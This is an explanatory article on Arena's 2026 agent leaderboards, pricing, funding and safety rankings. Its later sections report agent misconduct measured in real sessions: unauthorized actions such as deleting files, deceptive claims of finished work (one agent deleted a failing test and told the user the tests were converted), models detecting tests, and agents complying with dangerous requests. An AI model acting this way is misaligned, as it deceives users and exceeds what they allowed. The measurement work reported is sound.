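Arena picks the model at random for each session so that, with enough sessions, each model receives a similar mix of users and tasks. If users chose the model, a comparison of success rates could be badly misleading. Professional programmers might take their hardest problems to the most expensive model, which would then fail more often than a cheap model that people used for simpler tasks.

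Arena calls its method causal tracing. It treats the agent as a set of parts, each of which Arena could vary independently: the main model that decides which tools to call, any helper models, the instructions and the rest of the harness. In June, Arena varied only the main model. For each signal, it estimated the following difference:

effect of model A = average outcome when A runs the session − average outcome if every model were equally likely to run it

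Suppose, using invented numbers, that Arena assigns 1,000 tasks to three models but chooses model A more often than the other two.

| Model | Tasks | Successes | Success rate | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 350 | 70% | +10 points |
| B | 300 | 180 | 60% | 0 |
| C | 200 | 100 | 50% | −10 points |

The agents succeeded in 630 of the 1,000 tasks, or 63%, which is too high a baseline because half of the tasks went to A, the best model. Arena corrects for this by weighting each task. It divides the probability that the model would have in an equal draw by its actual probability, so a task run by A counts as 0.67 of a task, one run by B as 1.11 and one run by C as 1.67. The weighted success rate is 60%, the same as the average of the three models' success rates. A's effect is 70% minus 60%, or 10 percentage points.

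Arena repeats the calculation for each signal and averages the results. If A's effects on the five signals are +10, +6, +4, +2 and −2, its headline "net improvement" is +4. This average combines task completion with user satisfaction and working commands, so it does not mean that A completes 4% more tasks. A model could get the same score by doing very well on one signal and being mediocre on the rest.

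The method has two advantages over the Bradley–Terry model. It does not need a second agent in each session for comparison, which saves a great deal of money when one task can take an hour. It also lets Arena vary the harness as well as the model, so Arena could measure how much each contributed to an agent's success. Arena had promised rankings of other parts but started with only the main model.

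A model's net improvement depends on the other models in the draw. If Arena adds a fourth model with an 80% success rate to the example, the baseline rises to 65% and A's effect falls from +10 to +5, even though A hasn't changed. Arena also gives more weight to recent sessions, so the baseline keeps moving. Arena (2026) ranked Claude Opus 5 first among 49 models on 13 August, with a net improvement of 12.19%, based on almost 1.8 million sessions. Claude Opus 5.5 later reached 20.35%. This means Opus 5.5 was further above its competitors' average than Opus 5 had been, but the two scores don't measure how much better it was than Opus 5.

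### Prices and the November scale

Arena measures the cost of each session because a model with a low price per word can still be expensive if it takes many steps or needs many corrections. In a comparison that Arena published in the autumn, Opus 5.5 at its highest effort setting had a median cost of $6.17 a task. GPT-6.1 Sol cost $0.75, about an eighth as much, and achieved a net improvement of 13.72%, about two-thirds of Opus's.

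These costs apply to Arena's own harness, and the same model may cost a different amount to run in other software. In September, Arena reported that across 21 combinations of models and harnesses it tested, the choice of harness could change the cost considerably even when success rates were similar.

On 18 November, Arena replaced the percentages with an index and created separate rankings for coding, other knowledge work and chat. The new numbers look like Arena scores but come from agent sessions, not battles. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) of 22 November drew on 1,064,228 sessions and listed 69 entries, counting each effort setting of a model as a separate entry.

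| Model and setting | Coding Index | Task completion | Median cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 1,487 | 1,338 | $33.11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Max) | 1,380 | 1,334 | $8.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Max) | 1,329 | 1,346 | $8.38 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 1,291 | 1,293 | $2.17 |

Fable 5.2 led the index by 107 points, but Sonnet 5.5 ranked first for task completion at about a quarter of the price. Fable's lead must come from the other three signals (praise, response to corrections and reliable commands). A programmer who works closely with an agent may value those highly, but the task-completion ranking is more useful to someone who leaves it to run overnight.

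### What random assignment cannot fix

Even when tasks are assigned to models at random, users may report results more often for one model than for another. Suppose two models each succeed in 60 of 100 tasks, and users click "approve" after half of the successes. After a failure, half of the first model's users click "disapprove", but only a quarter of the second model's users do, perhaps because it fails so slowly that they have already left. If Arena leaves out tasks that nobody marked, the first model has 30 approvals and 20 disapprovals, a success rate of 60%. The second has 30 approvals and 10 disapprovals, a rate of 75%, although both models succeeded equally often.

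Users also have to notice mistakes before they can complain. The tenant will notice if the agent mixes up two plumbers she has met, but an investor may approve a financial analysis with an error in row 4,000. Surge AI's objection to careless votes applies here perhaps even more strongly, since an agent's finished work is longer than a chatbot's answer. Bash recovery and tool hallucination avoid this problem because they rely on errors the computer reports, but they measure how well the agent works, not whether the user got what she needed.

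The sessions also increasingly involve private data. Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026) records that users could connect GitHub code from August, and Gmail, Google Drive and their calendars from October. An agent can then read and act on information the user never typed into Arena. Arena states in its policy that it uses tools to remove personal and sensitive data before it shares conversations with providers, which is much harder to do for a mailbox than for a single prompt.

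### Accuracy scores, predicted votes and training

Arena also tried to correct for what voters miss in ordinary chat. On 18 March it published BullshitBench, a test of whether models challenge nonsensical questions. Arena reported that the share of answers clearly challenging the question ranged from 2% to 91% across more than 80 models. In July the company introduced a ranking that considers factual accuracy as well as votes, which partly addresses Surge AI's complaint that a confident false answer can win.

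AutoEval, also added that month, estimates a new model's score before enough people have voted, which helps laboratories with a release date. It uses reward models, programs that learn from past votes to predict which answers people would prefer. But a program trained on votes will also learn the voters' faults, and no new voter has seen the answers it scores. Arena found in September that language models, another kind of automated judge, preferred their own answers 70% more often than people did.

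In 2025, Singh and colleagues showed that training on data from the site could raise a small model's score on ArenaHard, and LMArena objected that ArenaHard was not the live leaderboard. A research post of 2 October 2026 provides evidence on whether such training can also raise a model's live ranking. Arena's researchers trained image models on 5 million of the site's votes, combined with scores from written criteria, and Arena reported that one of them, FLUX.2-dev, rose to second place on the live text-to-image ranking. In November the researchers reported a gain of 50 Arena points from another training method, in which an AI system tried out applications and judged how well they worked.

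The image result shows that someone with enough of Arena's votes can train a model to rise on Arena's live ranking, although the written criteria may account for part of the gain. It doesn't prove that large laboratories have improved their text models the same way. Voters may really prefer the new images, in which case the higher rank is deserved, but a provider without those votes is still at a disadvantage.

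### From $30 million to $100 million

On 29 June, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported that sales of the paid evaluation service had reached an annualized run rate of $100 million, or about $8.3 million a month, compared with $2.5 million in December. Angelopoulos wrote that the company had passed the mark within eight months of launching the service. The service launched on 16 September 2025, so that would be by mid-May, and Arena may have waited some weeks to announce it.

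Revenue would have had to grow about 22% a month on average from December to reach $8.3 million a month by June. At that steady pace, Arena would have sold about $32 million of evaluations in the first half of the year. The run rate is three times as high because it multiplies the best month so far by 12. Revenue was still consumption-based, which Sacra considers less predictable than subscriptions.

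Monthly visitors doubled from 5 million in January to 10 million in June, while Arena's annualized revenue run rate more than tripled. Annualized revenue per monthly visitor therefore rose from about $6 to $10. Customers were evidently buying more tests per visitor or paying more for each test.

The total of 82 million votes that Angelopoulos reported also helps clarify the inconsistent vote counts of 2025. LMArena had claimed about 53 million by early January, so users cast about 29 million in the next six months, or about 5 million a month. This is close to the 4 million a month that Felicis had reported, but less than half the rate implied by LMArena's own figures for late 2025. Unless voting fell by half while the audience doubled, the company must have counted votes differently at different times.

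A large audience does not guarantee this kind of income. Yupp, a similar service for comparing models, closed in March 2026 with more than 1.3 million users. LMArena had about that many monthly visitors when it became a company, although the two counts may not measure the same thing. LMArena also had a ranking that laboratories already used in their publicity, and those laboratories became its customers.

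### The Series B and what its price implies

On 8 October, Arena announced a $200 million Series B led by Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures, at a valuation of $3.1 billion. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026), an article on the investment site HedgeCo.Net, lists Salesforce Ventures, 01 Advisors, Dell Technologies Capital and Endeavor Catalyst among the other participants. It names Andreessen Horowitz, Felicis, AMP PBC, QuantumLight and The House Fund as returning investors.

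The list of investors differs from January's in ways that make the price somewhat better evidence of Arena's value. Existing shareholders led the Series A, but Khosla, which led this round, does not appear in the company's earlier lists of investors and so apparently had no stake. Salesforce and Dell both sell technology to businesses, the customers Arena most needs if it is to depend less on AI laboratories, and their investment arms may hope to use or resell its evaluations. UC Investments, which led the two previous rounds, is not on the article's list, but the list is incomplete, so it may still have taken part.

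AMP PBC and QuantumLight are described as existing investors but were not among the eight firms that LMArena named in January. They could have bought shares between the rounds or belonged to the unnamed "others" in the seed round.

The published accounts call January's $1.7 billion a post-money valuation but leave open whether the $3.1 billion includes the new cash. The difference is modest:

| | If $3.1 billion is post-money | If $3.1 billion is pre-money |
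|---|---|---|
| Value including the new cash | $3.1 billion | $3.3 billion |
| Share of the company sold | 6.5% | 6.1% |
| Rise in the share price since January | 1.7 times | 1.8 times |
| Multiple of a $100 million run rate | 31 | 33 |

Companies usually announce the post-money valuation because it is larger, so the multiple was more likely 31, down from 57 in January. The run rate had more than tripled while the valuation had grown to 1.8 times its January level, so investors paid much less for each dollar of revenue. This is normal as a company grows, because part of the growth they were paying for has already happened.

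If the Series B figure is post-money and Arena issued no other new shares, the shares that investors bought for $150 million in January were worth about $256 million nine months later. That paper gain is far above a 20% annual return, but nobody has had to sell the shares at that price.

The multiple of 31 compares October's valuation with June's run rate. If sales had kept growing by 22% a month, the run rate would have reached about $180 million by September, and the valuation would have been only 17 times that. But Arena still described its revenue as more than $100 million, and outsiders can't tell whether growth had slowed considerably or the company was repeating an old milestone. If the run rate had stayed at $100 million, the valuation would still be high compared with the 20 times revenue that investors had paid for Mercor a year earlier.

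### The Alignment Index

Arena released its Alignment Index on the same day as the funding news. Alignment here means that an AI system acts as its user intends. In the funding announcement, quoted in the Chinese technology news report *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (IT之家, 2026), Arena argued that fixed tests stop working once models can detect that they are being tested. Real users' sessions are harder to recognize as tests, but a model could still learn to recognize them from the peculiarities of Arena's harness, which runs every session on the site.

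The company compared 27 models across 90,000 agent sessions and looked for three kinds of failure:

- An unauthorized action is something the user did not ask for or allow, such as deleting files.
- False attribution means crediting a statement or fact to the wrong source.
- Deceptive completion means claiming to have finished work that the agent did not do, including checks it never ran. Arena had called a version of this "bluffing" in June.

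Arena named GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 among the highest-scoring models and found that newer generations did better than older ones. According to IT之家, several OpenAI models were near the top, Opus 5.5 was sixth and Claude Fable was ninth. OpenAI and xAI, the developer of Grok, were both on the customer list that LMArena published in January. This is weak grounds for suspicion, because most leading laboratories buy Arena's tests, but it is a reason to want to see the individual judgments behind the scores.

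The leading model of the 27 tested had an unauthorized action rate of only 0.89%, but such actions occurred in about one in eight sessions of 20 or more messages. Long sessions give an agent many more chances to go wrong. If each message carried a 0.67% chance of an unauthorized action, a three-message session would contain one about 2% of the time, and a 20-message session about 12.5% of the time, or one in eight. The real risk probably varies from message to message, since longer jobs also involve more files and more powerful tools. The higher figure is more relevant to anyone planning to give an agent a full day's work.

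Small differences between the top models mean little. The 27 models averaged about 3,300 sessions each, out of 90,000 in total. If the 0.89% is a share of sessions and the leader had an average number, its rate is based on about 30 unauthorized actions, with a margin of error of about 0.3 percentage points either way. A model with a rate of 1.2% could then be just as good.

The labels are a larger source of doubt. At five minutes a session, people would need 7,500 hours to read all 90,000 traces, so software presumably did most of the labeling. When failures are this rare, even a small error rate in labeling can distort the result. A judge that wrongly flagged one in every 200 harmless sessions would produce a failure rate of 0.5% for a model that never did anything wrong, more than half of the leader's 0.89%. If an AI model did the judging, it may also have been more lenient with its own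 maker's models, given Arena's finding about self-preference, though that finding concerned choices between answers and may not apply to labeling failures.

An independent study by Selena Zhang for the AI research organization Transluce, *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), found similar failures at a rate that makes Arena's figures plausible. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of the 8,600 real coding sessions it examined. In one case, an agent deleted a software test that it could not convert to a new format, then told the user with a green check mark that it had converted the tests. The study counted only severe cases in coding, so its rate should not match Arena's exactly.

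### Dangerous requests, December 2026

The Alignment Index concerns agents that go beyond what an ordinary user wants. On 3 December, Arena released a preview of a different ranking, which tests whether agents will carry out requests they should refuse. *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技, describes the method. Arena selected 735 dangerous requests from 180,000 real conversations, covering cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy. It gave each request to 15 open-weight models, five times per model, in a sandbox, a closed environment with no internet connection or access to real accounts. Other models then judged whether the agent had helped.

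On average, the agents complied in about 15% of runs. Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, had the lowest rate at 3.6%, followed by Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 8.4%. MiniMax's M3.1 Flash had the highest at 44.2%. Agents helped with fraud more often (18.9%) than with cyberattacks (11.6%).

Over five attempts at the same request, the average rose to 28.8% and M3.1 Flash's figure to 68.3%. These higher figures probably count the requests that a model carried out at least once. 凤凰网科技 interpreted the rise as persistence weakening the models' refusals, which is doubtful because no user was there to press the point and the five runs appear to have been separate attempts. If M3.1 Flash had a 44.2% chance of complying with every request on each run, it would have carried out about 95% of the requests at least once in five runs. It seems instead to have refused nearly a third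 of the requests every time and complied in about 65% of its runs on the rest.

An agent's first action strongly predicted whether it would comply. Agents that began by using a tool complied in 26.9% of runs, compared with 2.1% for those that began with a written reply. The overall average of 15% implies that about half of the runs began with a tool. Making an agent write first would not necessarily make it safer, since a model that is going to refuse has little reason to use a tool. In 29.5% of cases, an agent refused only after taking some action, and a safety test based only on the final message would have counted these as ordinary refusals.

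A model could come first in the preview by refusing everything. Two days earlier, *Toward a safer future* (2026), from rival Artificial Analysis, had introduced a safety index that addresses this by also checking whether models still answer harmless requests. The index combines four public tests with a new one that uses common tricks to get around refusals. Arena's requests came from real users and its agents had real tools to misuse, so the two rankings could reasonably disagree about the same model.

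Arena had not yet tested closed models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini in this way, but said it would do so next.
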